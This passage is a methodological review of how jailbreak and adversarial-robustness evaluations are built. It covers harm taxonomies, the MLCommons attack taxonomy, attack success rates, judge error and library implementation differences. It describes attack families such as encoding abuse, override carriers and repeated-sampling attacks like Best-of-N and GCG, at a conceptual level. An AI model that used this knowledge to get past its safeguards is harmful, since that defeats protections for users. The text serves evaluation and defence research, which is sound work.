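Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, sort 510 harmful behaviours into seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. They had GPT-4 summarise the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies, then wrote the behaviours by hand using the summary as a guide. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, present a general safety benchmark from MLCommons with twelve categories, which an open working group chose by consensus. The benchmark calls types of harm "hazards" and divides them into physical, nonphysical and contextual hazards.

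| Benchmark | Harm categories | Requests | Division of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7 | 510 | 400 text only, 110 with an image |
| StrongREJECT | 6 | 313 | A smaller version has 60 |
| JailbreakBench | Its own scheme | 100 | One fixed set |
| AILuminate | 12 | Over 24,000 per language | A public practice set and a private official set |
| MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 | 11 | 264 | 24 per category |

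The figures for StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench come from *AdversariaLLM*, the toolbox paper by Beyer and colleagues. The same passage describes HarmBench as 520 prompts in six categories, while the HarmBench paper gives 510 in seven. None of the subsets that Mazeika and colleagues define explains the difference. Leaving out copyright would reduce the categories to six, but it would also take the total below 510. The mistake may be only in the description, since the toolbox could still load the correct file. However, a reader who calculated category weights from that description would get them wrong, and the StrongREJECT figures are worth checking against the original because they come from the same passage.

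The term "AILuminate prompts" is also too vague to identify a test set. The public practice set has about 12,000 prompts. For version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons measured models' ordinary behaviour on 1,200 prompts from a demonstration set with twelve categories. Version 1.0 used 264 prompts from the practice set and dropped the category of specialised advice, which covers topics such as medicine and law. The assessment standard requires only a disclaimer on those topics, and Maple and colleagues saw little point in testing whether an attacker could remove it.

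Even schemes of similar size divide harms differently. Judging by the names alone, HarmBench's copyright category corresponds closely to AILuminate's intellectual property category, while HarmBench's "illegal activities" could include material from at least three AILuminate categories: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes and sex-related crimes. Of the two, only AILuminate has separate categories for privacy and for suicide and self-harm, and only HarmBench has one for misinformation. A benchmark without a category for a harm may still include requests about it, but readers can't look up a separate score for them. Maple and colleagues add that SORRY-Bench, SALAD-Bench and JailbreakBench each define their own harm scheme, so a result for one harm does not transfer from one benchmark to another.

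HarmBench also sorts its behaviours by the form of the test. It has 200 standard requests, 100 about copyright, 100 that come with a passage of context and 110 that come with an image. The contextual and image requests refer to specific details, so a search engine would be unlikely to answer them, and they test whether a model adds to what is already public. Two studies can therefore report results for the same harm but have tested different things, if one used short standard requests and the other used requests with context.

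### How category weights change a score

An overall attack success rate is a weighted average of the rates for the categories:

overall rate = Σ w_c · r_c

Here r_c is the success rate in category c and w_c is that category's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Averaging by prompt sets w_c to the category's share of the prompts, while averaging by category sets it to 1/C, where C is the number of categories.

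Suppose an attack on model A succeeds on 60% of the prompts in one category and 10% in another. If 80% of the prompts belong to the first category, the average by prompt is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%. If only 20% belong to it, the average is 20%. The average by category is 35% in both cases. If the same attack succeeds on model B 30% of the time in both categories, B's average is 30% however the prompts are divided. Averaged by prompt, A therefore appears more vulnerable than B in the first case and less vulnerable in the second.

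| Share of prompts in the two categories | Model A | Model B | Model that looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 50% | 30% | B |
| 50% and 50% | 35% | 30% | B |
| 20% and 80% | 20% | 30% | A |

The ranking changes when the first category makes up 40% of the set. The people who assembled the prompts may have determined that share simply by how many requests they wrote for each category.

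An attack's success rate on HarmBench can vary widely depending on which groups of requests are included and how the results are averaged. A hypothetical attack that succeeds on 60% of the standard requests and 10% of the requests in each of the other three groups would have a success rate of 29.6% over all 510 requests, 35% over the 400 text requests and 43.3% over the 300 text requests outside the copyright group. The average over the four groups would be 22.5%. Without further detail, "attack success rate on HarmBench" could refer to any of these four numbers. Beyer and colleagues, for example, ran one of their comparisons on the part of HarmBench without copyright requests.

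Averaging by category stops a large category from dominating the score, but it makes the score depend on how the taxonomy splits the harms. Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark has separate categories for sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation and sexual content, which together make up 3 of 11 categories, or 27% of the weight. If MLCommons merged them, they would be 1 of 9 categories, or 11% of the weight, even with the same requests and responses.

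Rates for small categories are also noisy. With 24 independent requests and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for all 264. Running many attacks on the same 24 requests cannot show how the model would handle other requests about the same harm.

Those 24 prompts were also not chosen at random. For each harm, Maple and colleagues kept practice prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of twelve screening models. They ranked these prompts by how many models had responded safely and kept the top 75. Two reviewers then chose 24, preferring short, direct requests that suited many kinds of attack. This selection suits a jailbreak test, since an attack can only reveal a weakness on requests that models normally refuse. But the rate for each harm then describes a selected kind of request, and a difference between two harms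 may partly reflect the selection.

Neither average measures risk. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), the paper on version 0.7 of the MLCommons benchmark, defines risk as the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity. Weighting by risk would require estimates of both for every category, and these would differ between a children's tutor and a programming assistant. Publishing the rate and the number of prompts for each category is safer, because readers can then apply weights that suit their own use.

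### The MLCommons attack taxonomy

Version 0.7, published in February 2026, contains a taxonomy and a method for building future tests. MLCommons (2026) states that it is not a benchmark release. The taxonomy covers attacks that a user can carry out in a single message, without access to the model's weights or system instructions. It has four families, which divide into eight categories and then seventeen leaves:

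- Perturbation changes how a request is worded but keeps its meaning.
- Encoding Abuse puts the request into another representation or format.
- Overt Carriers openly try to override the model's rules.
- Composition & Ordering relies on how the parts of a message are arranged.

To build the tree, Maple and colleagues searched academic databases for work from 2015 to 2025 and added attacks from public collections kept by practitioners. They drafted the families from existing knowledge, sorted the collected attacks into the draft, and revised it wherever an attack fitted two places or none. They stopped when every attack had exactly one leaf, every leaf had at least one real example, and another round led to no changes. This shows that the tree fits the attacks used to build it. People who had no part in the design could test whether it fits attacks in general by sorting a fresh collection.

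They also compared the taxonomy with eight earlier frameworks on six requirements, such as covering only prompts and splitting each branch by a single rule. Their own taxonomy met all six, and none of the others met more than three. They wrote the requirements for the purpose their taxonomy serves, which makes this result less impressive. A framework for assigning security work to engineering teams, for example, does not need to put every prompt in a single category.

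Because each attack belongs to exactly one leaf, the leaf counts add up to the total, and researchers can draw the same number of attacks from each branch. MLCommons can add leaves for new mechanisms without changing the meaning of the old ones, so releases can be compared. The rule also makes gaps easy to see. Version 1.0 implements twelve attacks, so it can cover at most 12 of the 17 leaves, and its analysis includes only eleven of the attacks. Maple and colleagues therefore claim to cover the eight categories but not every leaf.

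These advantages depend on different people choosing the same leaf for a given prompt. Maple and colleagues call the assignment deterministic, and their labelling guide gives each leaf a definition, examples, and cues for what to include and exclude. The version 0.7 paper says that membership will depend only on the observable properties of the prompt. Yet within the perturbation family, the taxonomy separates edits made by hand for one prompt from edits designed for reuse across many, often by automated search. Both methods could produce the same text, and a labeller with only that text could not tell which leaf it belonged to. MLCommons records where each attack came from, so its staff can apply the rule more reliably than an outsider can.

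A study of agreement would have several annotators label the same attacks independently, and would need to correct for chance agreement. Two annotators who each use all seventeen leaves equally often would agree on 5.9% of attacks by chance. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, divides their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If they agree on 80% of attacks, kappa is (0.80 − 0.059)/(1 − 0.059), or 0.79. The sample should include attacks from outside the collection used to design the tree, because the designers revised the definitions to fit that collection.

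In version 1.0, Maple and colleagues also use the taxonomy to replace invalid prompts. When an attack produces one, they substitute a valid prompt from a different attack in the same category. This keeps the categories balanced but assumes that attacks within a category are roughly interchangeable. If the replacement is much stronger or weaker than the original, the category's success rate changes even if the models stay the same.

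### Attacks that combine mechanisms

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* notes that a single attack often combines several basic techniques. If one mechanism dominates, version 0.7 places the attack in that mechanism's leaf, and the label omits the others. If none clearly dominates, the attack is left out of the taxonomy until a later version.

An invented example shows how each choice affects the results. Suppose researchers try 100 attacks, of which 60 use only mechanism A, 20 use only mechanism B and 20 use both. Attacks with one mechanism succeed 20% of the time, and attacks with both succeed 90% of the time.

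| Treatment of the 20 combined attacks | Rate for A | Rate for B | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them under A | 37.5% | 20% | 34% |
| Leave them out | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Give them a category of their own | 20% | 20% | 34%, with 90% for the combined category |

Counting the combined attacks under A makes that mechanism look almost twice as effective as it is alone, while leaving them out removes the most successful attacks from the test. A separate category is clearest in this example. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) has such a category, "mixed attacks", for attacks that draw on at least two of its other groups. But this kind of category can group unrelated attacks together. Four basic mechanisms allow eleven combinations of two or more, and a developer could not tell from a single success rate which combination to defend against.

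Recording every mechanism, and marking one as dominant where possible, would preserve most of what each approach offers. Researchers could use the dominant labels to get totals that add up, and the full list to study combinations. This would take more work and probably lower agreement between annotators, who would have to notice every mechanism. For a benchmark meant to cover the ways in which a model can fail, these drawbacks seem preferable to leaving combined attacks out.

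### Mapping one taxonomy onto another

*SoK* (2026), a review of prompt-injection attacks, maps the MLCommons categories onto its own taxonomy and finds no one-to-one match. Some categories split across several classes, and some entries fall outside the taxonomy because they describe how an attacker searches for a prompt. Such mismatches make it harder for researchers to convert results between taxonomies.

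When another taxonomy splits a category into several classes, it is impossible to convert the category's score from published averages alone. Suppose a category has a success rate of 30%, and another taxonomy divides its attempts equally between two classes. The rate for either class could be anything from 0% to 60%, as long as the two average 30%. Converting HarmBench's "illegal activities" score into AILuminate's categories would have the same problem. A proper conversion requires the result for each prompt and its label in both taxonomies.

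### Duplicates and overlap

*Position* (2025) criticises current safety evaluations, in part because their datasets are small, fragmented and repetitive. Repetition implicitly gives some requests more weight in the score. Suppose a set of 100 prompts contains ten rewordings of one request and 90 unrelated requests. If a model treats all ten rewordings alike, that request can move the score by ten points, while each of the others can move it by only one. On the same assumption, the set has the sampling error of about 53 independent prompts, calculated as 100²/(90 × 1² + 10²).

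Exact copies are easy to remove, but deciding whether two differently worded requests are the same takes judgment. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues divide the behaviours into 100 for validation and 410 for testing, and they forbid developers from tuning an attack or defence on any behaviour that is semantically identical to one in the test set. Enforcing this rule would require a way to decide semantic identity and access to the developers' data. Some rewordings also belong in a test, because a model that refuses a request in one form but accepts it in another has a weakness. The analysis should then give each group of rewordings the same total weight as a single request.

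Mazeika and colleagues modelled the standard behaviours in HarmBench on earlier collections, including AdvBench and the set from a 2023 red-teaming competition. JailbreakBench combines new behaviours with some from earlier work, including work by HarmBench's developers. Because of this overlap, a model's success on both benchmarks is weaker evidence than success on two unrelated ones. Anyone who pools the benchmarks to get a larger sample should first check for shared and closely related requests.

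### One shared taxonomy or several

Without a shared scheme, researchers tend to build their own. Mazeika and colleagues listed ten papers on automated attacks and found nine different evaluation setups, so it was unclear how the attacks ranked. Maple and colleagues argue that a model may appear to improve between two tests only because the second used a different mixture of attacks. A shared attack taxonomy with fixed quotas would rule out that explanation. It would also let auditors see what a test covers without reading thousands of prompts, which matters when a company uses the result to justify a purchase or a release.

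The argument for having several taxonomies is that people need them for different decisions. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that risk managers group threats by outcome, while engineers group them by the part of the system that needs repair. There can also be good reasons for a research benchmark to be narrow. FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, concentrates on offensive cyber operations and weapons capable of mass harm, and leaves out hate and self-harm. Making it follow a general taxonomy would add categories that its developers never meant to study.

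A more serious objection to a single scheme is that everyone who adopts it also adopts its omissions. The MLCommons attack taxonomy leaves out attacks spread over several messages, attacks in other languages, instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs, and tampering with training data. Maple and colleagues list these exclusions and defend them as a way to keep the first version controlled and repeatable. AILuminate evaluates one response at a time, so it also doesn't cover harms that build up over a long conversation. Benchmarks with different scopes have gaps too, but are less likely to share them. If every benchmark followed the MLCommons scheme, a model could do well on all of them without being tested against attacks spread over several messages.

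Sharing labels is more useful than requiring every group to use the same test. Researchers can keep their own prompts and categories and add a common label to each prompt, along with the verdict on the response. Others could then regroup the results, change the weights, find duplicates and compare the parts that match. A file of predicted classes similarly lets others rescore an image experiment with another class tree. For dangerous prompts, researchers could often publish only a request number and its labels, though readers would then have to trust the labels. Labels cannot fill gaps in the tests, so a common scheme also needs a published list of what it leaves out and some testers who work outside it.

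## Controlled comparisons of attack code and scoring code

Two groups can use the same model, data and labels and get different scores because their attack code or scoring code differs. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change only that code and keep the models and inputs fixed.

### Equal budgets for image attacks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran such an experiment for gradient-based attacks on image classifiers. It took 20 attacks from six public libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, ART, TorchAttacks and DeepRobust) and added the original code where available. Counting each version once for every norm gives 102 implementations. The study ran all of them against five CIFAR-10 classifiers and the more promising ones against four ImageNet classifiers. The paper mentions 815 experiments, but its breakdown (510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet) adds up to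 650.

Cinà and colleagues limit each attack to a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, because attacks with the same number of steps can need different amounts of computation. A forward pass computes the model's output and a backward pass computes a gradient. A simple attack needs one of each per step, so the limit allows it 1,000 steps. Other attacks need extra passes for restarts or for tuning their settings.

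A wrapper around the classifier enforces the limit, so the attack code doesn't need to be edited. The wrapper counts the passes and, once the attack reaches the limit, returns the correct class and a gradient of zero. The attack can keep running, but it makes no more progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example so far, because some programs return the last one they tried even if an earlier one was better.

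Some attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model, while others, like PGD, work within a fixed perturbation budget ε. To compare the two kinds, Cinà and colleagues run each fixed-budget attack at ten values of ε. They double ε after a failure and halve it after a success, then narrow the range. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, which leaves about 100 steps for each. A fixed-budget attack that ranks low here may still be strong when it uses all 2,000 passes at one value, such as 8/255.

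Attacks that use the same number of passes can also take different amounts of time. On ImageNet under the ℓ1 norm, APGD, the self-tuning version of PGD included in AutoAttack, took three times as long as an attack called PDPGD and scored only slightly higher.

### The optimality score

To rank the attacks, Cinà and colleagues plot the model's robust accuracy against ε. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner, which leaves a smaller area under it. They also build a reference curve from the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found for each image. The score for one attack on one model is

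optimality = (ρ₀ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ · ε₀ − A*)

where ρ₀ is the accuracy before any attack, A the area under the attack's curve, A* the area under the reference curve, and ε₀ the smallest ε at which the reference curve reaches zero. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. The final score is the average over all the models.

Each image that the model classified correctly before the attack adds to the total ε₀ minus the smallest change found, or nothing if that change is larger than ε₀. Suppose the smallest known changes for three such images are 2, 4 and 6, so ε₀ is 6 and the reference total is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6. An attack that needs changes of 3, 4 and 9 has a total of 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, so its optimality is 5/6, or 83%.

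The score depends heavily on the hardest image. If a fourth image needs a change of 20 and the attack matches the reference on it, ε₀ becomes 20 and the attack's optimality rises to 44/48, or 92%, although it did no better on the first three. Scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same models and images. The reference is only the best result so far, so a stronger new attack can lower every older score.

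### The same attack in different libraries

The largest differences that Cinà and colleagues found between versions of one attack concern APGD:

| Dataset and norm | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Original or AdvLib, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | Original, 90.9% | ART, about 26% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original, 36.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib, 97.0% | Original, 39.1% |

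Cinà and colleagues trace ART's low ℓ1 score to a default setting. ART starts the attack from five random points and the original from one, so ART's version uses up its passes before it can try small values of ε. The low score therefore reflects ART's defaults under this cap. Extra starts would normally help with unlimited computing time, so a user with more time might see a smaller gap. Some of the difference may also come from the algorithm, because the results list the 90.9% under APGD-ℓ1, a variant made for that norm, and ART's score under plain APGD. That mismatch doesn't affect the 20-point gap under the ℓ∞ norm.

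On ImageNet, the original code did much worse than AdvLib's rewrite. Cinà and colleagues note that the two versions have different default loss functions, which is a plausible cause. The two performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, so a researcher who compared them only on that dataset would have missed the difference.

In some versions of two other attacks, FAB and CW, the code computes two gradients in separate backward passes where one pass would be enough. The extra pass wastes part of the budget but does not make the mathematics wrong. Cinà and colleagues also describe three errors that make programs crash, such as an index that runs past the end of a list. A crash alerts the user, but a program that finishes normally after a poor search produces a plausible robust accuracy that is too high.

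An attack that fails even when it may change images without limit, a warning sign mentioned earlier, can also point to weak code. Foolbox's version of the BB attack succeeded on only about 38% of CIFAR-10 images under the ℓ1 norm. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues summarise these experiments and warn against relying on library code without testing it first. A new attack also looks better than it is if its developers compare it with a weak version of an old one.

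### Text processing in attacks on language models

Attack code for language models must also convert between text and tokens. Many automated attacks search over tokens, but users of an online service can send only text, which the service converts to tokens. The resulting tokens may differ from those the attack found, so an attack can appear to succeed with a token sequence that no typed message would produce.

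Earlier tools screened for such sequences by converting the attacker's part of the message to text and back, then checking that it was unchanged. Beyer and colleagues found that this check misses tokens that merge across the border between the attacker's text and the rest of the conversation. Their toolbox, *AdversariaLLM*, checks the whole conversation. Across 3,000 runs of GCG, a widely used automated attack, it rejected 56.4% of the 750,000 candidates, compared with 54.7% for an earlier tool. The difference is small but affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that passed the old check were unusable.

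This fix and others, such as changes to the handling of spaces and end-of-turn tokens, together produced the rise of up to 28% in attack success rates mentioned earlier. Beyer and colleagues do not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. A starting rate of 50% would become 78% on the first reading and 64% on the second. Their graph shows only one attack on one model, Llama 2 7B, so it is also unclear how typical the largest gain is. They report the combined effect of the corrections, not how much each one contributed. Still, the older code clearly made the models look more robust than they were, as a weak attack does with image models.

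The new code also reduces a discrepancy that can arise when programs process several requests together, as they often do to save time. Requests of unequal length need padding, and the replies can then differ from those the model gives when it handles each request alone, even without random sampling. For Llama 3.1 8B, the new code reproduced the one-at-a-time reply in 71% of cases, compared with 19% for the standard code.

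Those percentages apply only to that model. *AdversariaLLM* also gives the average number of tokens that match before the replies diverge:

| Model | Standard code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.3 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 23.7 | 30.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 54.5 | 45.6 |

The new code did worse than the old on Phi-3-mini. The two sets of figures for Llama 3.1 are also hard to reconcile. If 71% of its replies had matched for the full 256 tokens that Beyer and colleagues mention, the average match would be at least 182 tokens. Many of the replies may have been short, or the figures may come from different runs. A changed reply need not change the verdict, since a reworded refusal still counts as a refusal. The gap between 71% and 19% is therefore weak evidence of how far the attack success rate would move.

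The toolbox records how much compute each attack uses, whereas AttackBench sets a limit. It separates the compute used to find a prompt from the compute used to sample replies. GCG uses most of its compute on the search, while an attack called Best-of-N uses almost all of it on repeated attempts. A single total would hide this difference, which matters when the target limits how many messages an attacker can send.

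### How judges reach a verdict

Four designs of judge are common:

- Refusal matching is the phrase-list rule behind the 96.0% success rate that Nguyen and colleagues questioned.
- A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. HarmBench's classifier, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B, reads a description of the harmful behaviour together with the reply and decides whether the reply is an instance of it.
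- A prompted model is a general-purpose language model with written instructions for judging. JailbreakBench asks for a single overall verdict, while a benchmark called JailbreakRadar requires the reply to meet three criteria.
- A graded rubric scores several qualities and combines them. StrongREJECT's rubric gives a refusal zero and rates other replies on how specific and how convincing they are.

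StrongREJECT's rubric is meant to account for models that appear to comply without providing anything useful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that most earlier automated judges overestimated how well attacks worked on average, especially judges that matched refusal phrases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rubric's scores averaged only 0.012 above those of human graders, and its ranking of attacks had a correlation of 0.846 with theirs. The average difference is small partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. On replies that people scored above zero, the rubric was off by 0.196 on average, so it is more reliable for ranking attacks than for assessing a single partly harmful reply.

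Two judges can disagree even when each applies its own standard correctly. StrongREJECT's rubric gives vague instructions a low score. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) assessed whether the model was trying to comply, so they could label instructions harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work in practice. Turning graded scores into a success rate also requires a cut-off, and moving it changes the rate even though the grades stay the same.

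JudgeZoo, the companion package to *AdversariaLLM*, collects 13 judges from earlier work behind one interface. It warns users when their choices, such as the underlying language model, differ from the published set-up. This helps because two papers may use the StrongREJECT rubric with different language models.

### Several judges on the same replies

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. Five of the judges need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that differences between them would come from their instructions and procedure. Mu ran the sixth, HarmBench's classifier, as released. JADES, which divides a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, was the most accurate judge on both sets. On the first set, 400 replies that included refusals,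 JADES agreed with the human labels in 92.3% of cases, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT's rubric and 88.3% for HarmBench's classifier.

The second set has 330 replies without any refusals, and human labellers considered 73 of them successful attacks. The percentages that Mu reports imply these counts for three of the judges:

| Judge | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Measured success rate |
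|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73 | – | – | 22.1% |
| JADES | 67 | 10 | 6 | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 65 | 15 | 8 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 30 | 18 | 25.8% |

JailbreakBench's judge got 48 replies wrong, three times as many as JADES, but its success rate is only 3.7 points above the human one because most of its false positives and false negatives cancel out. They would not cancel out on a set with few successful attacks, where the judge could miss only a few successes but wrongly flag many failures. A success rate close to the human one is therefore weak evidence that a judge is accurate.

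Mu's ranking needs some caution because both sets are small and in English, and each comes from a group that also developed one of the judges. JADES did well on the other group's data too, so favouritism is a less likely explanation for its lead. Mu also counted partial successes as successes, and a stricter rule could favour another judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared the verdicts of four judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels. The replies came from running five attacks on four language models with 100 HarmBench requests. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The accuracy of HarmBench's classifier fell to 45% for one combination of model and attack. Changing the cut-off for calling a reply harmful did not help much, because the judges' scores barely separated harmful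 replies from harmless ones.

The two studies differ mainly in which replies they include. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only replies that a trained version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies are plain refusals, and a judge classifies all of those correctly but only 55 of the other 100. Its accuracy is 95.5% over the full set and 55% on the harder replies. The near-chance result therefore applies to replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful. These replies still matter because they determine whether a paper reports a success.

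The paper reports that its sample contains 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. It also reports that the number of replies falls with each step up the five-point harm scale. The two harmless levels must therefore hold at least 40% of the replies, so the harmless share cannot be 22%. The counts are probably right, which would mean that only about 22% of the replies StrongREJECT flagged were harmful.

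A judge that rarely errs on any single reply can still produce this low figure. Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts per request. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that catches it but also flags 0.5% of the harmless replies will make about five false reports for every true one. When the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flagged replies that were truly harmful, Best-of-N dropped from the best attack to the worst in one of their comparisons. This correction removes false successes but does not restore the harmful replies that the judge missed. The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged replies per request before declaring a success.

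### How judge error distorts a comparison

If a judge catches a share t of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, then for one attempt per request

expected measured rate = t · a + f · (1 − a)

where a is the true success rate. Take a judge with t = 90% and f = 10%. For a model with a true rate of 5%, the measured rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%, or 14%. For a model with a true rate of 10%, it is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%. One model is twice as vulnerable as the other, but its measured rate is less than a third higher. The difference in points shrinks much less, from 5 to 4, so ratios between low success rates are especially unreliable.

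Anyone who knows t and f can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

For the measured 14%, this gives (14 − 10)/80, or 5%. But f is an estimate, and if it comes from 100 harmless replies, its standard error is 3 percentage points. Using 13% instead of 10% would lower the corrected rate to about 1%, and using 7% would raise it to about 8%. When success rates are low, the correction is therefore only useful if f is estimated from many labelled harmless replies.

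Repeated attempts make false reports more common. If the judge has a 10% chance of falsely reporting success on each attempt and its errors are independent, a model that never complies would have a measured success rate of 65% after ten attempts per request, because the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.9¹⁰. Errors on similar replies are likely to be correlated, which would lower the figure.

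A judge's error rates can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the average measured rate is 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones for the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and attack.

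### When success rates measure the same thing

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two success rates are comparable if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and are valid measurements of those quantities. Judge error violates the second condition. Even with a perfect judge, two rates would violate the first condition if researchers combined attempts differently.

Their main example is a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate on Llama 2 13B for their own attack and 31% for GCG. Their attack drew eight replies under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG had a single reply per request. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so the two percentages don't show which attack is stronger for the same effort.

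Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as sampling became more random. More random sampling gave more requests a small chance of success on each attempt, and many of those requests succeeded at least once when repeated.

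Chouldechova and colleagues also tested a simple baseline, sending each of the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' study unaltered to Llama 2 7B 50 times. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks in the original study had reached 88% with about the same number of attempts, though the judges were not identical, so the five-point difference is approximate. Still, a new attack that relies on repeated attempts should have to beat simple repetition, and Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to show that it does.

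### What shared code fixes

Running every attack through the same version of a library, with the same settings, removes many accidental differences between groups in the loss function, number of restarts, text conversion and judge instructions. Shared code can also record the budget and save the replies automatically. Researchers still have to decide whether an attack suits a particular defence and whether a judge's definition of harm suits the question.

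Shared code also spreads its errors. If every group used an attack that missed the same adversarial examples, their robust accuracies would agree closely and all be too high. For example, *AdversariaLLM* corrected a token check that had the same gap in three earlier code bases, including HarmBench, so similar results from those three would have seemed to confirm one another.

Judges can also make the same errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests but were consistently wrong. A judge that was right about half the time overall was right in as few as 17% of the cases that all the others misjudged. A majority vote would not fix such errors.

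Finding a shared error requires a check that doesn't depend on the shared code. For images, this can be a second implementation of the attack. For language models, it means human labels, which must cover some of the replies on which all the judges agree.

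## Leaderboards built on a standard attack

A leaderboard goes beyond shared attack code because one group runs the same attack on everyone's models and publishes the ranking. The main leaderboard for image classifiers is RobustBench. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. Croce and colleagues, who maintain it, score models with AutoAttack, so the ranking can be wrong if AutoAttack misses adversarial examples that exist.

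### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein saw two weaknesses in ordinary PGD besides its fixed step size. It does not adjust to the number of steps left, and it does not react when the search stalls. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), begins with steps of 2ε, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. In a run of 100 steps the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack searches widely at first and makes finer adjustments later.

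AutoAttack runs two forms of APGD and two other attacks, in this order:

- APGD with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, takes 100 steps from a single start.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, explained below, takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the boundary between the correct class and a target class, treating the boundary as flat at each step. It succeeds if that change is no larger than ε. It also tries nine targets, because the untargeted version needs a gradient for every class and becomes too expensive on ImageNet.
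- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes, sends the image to the model and keeps a change if the scores move in the right direction, for up to 5,000 queries.

Each attack runs only on the images that withstood the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The robust accuracies (in per cent) of four of the CIFAR-10 defences that Croce and Hein tested show why the attacks are combined.

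| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Neural level sets | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

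Three of the attacks agree to within half a point on the adversarially trained model. On each of the other models, at least one attack fails badly, and which one fails varies by model. The cross-entropy attack is nearly useless against the level-set model, and FAB fails on every image against the k-winners-take-all model.

### A loss that ignores scale

The level-set model is the earlier example of gradient masking through very large raw scores. Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to avoid this problem ("logits" is another name for the raw scores):

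DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the raw score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model is right and positive when another class scores higher than the correct one. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss and its gradient stay the same. Adding a constant to every score also changes nothing, because the constant cancels in each difference.

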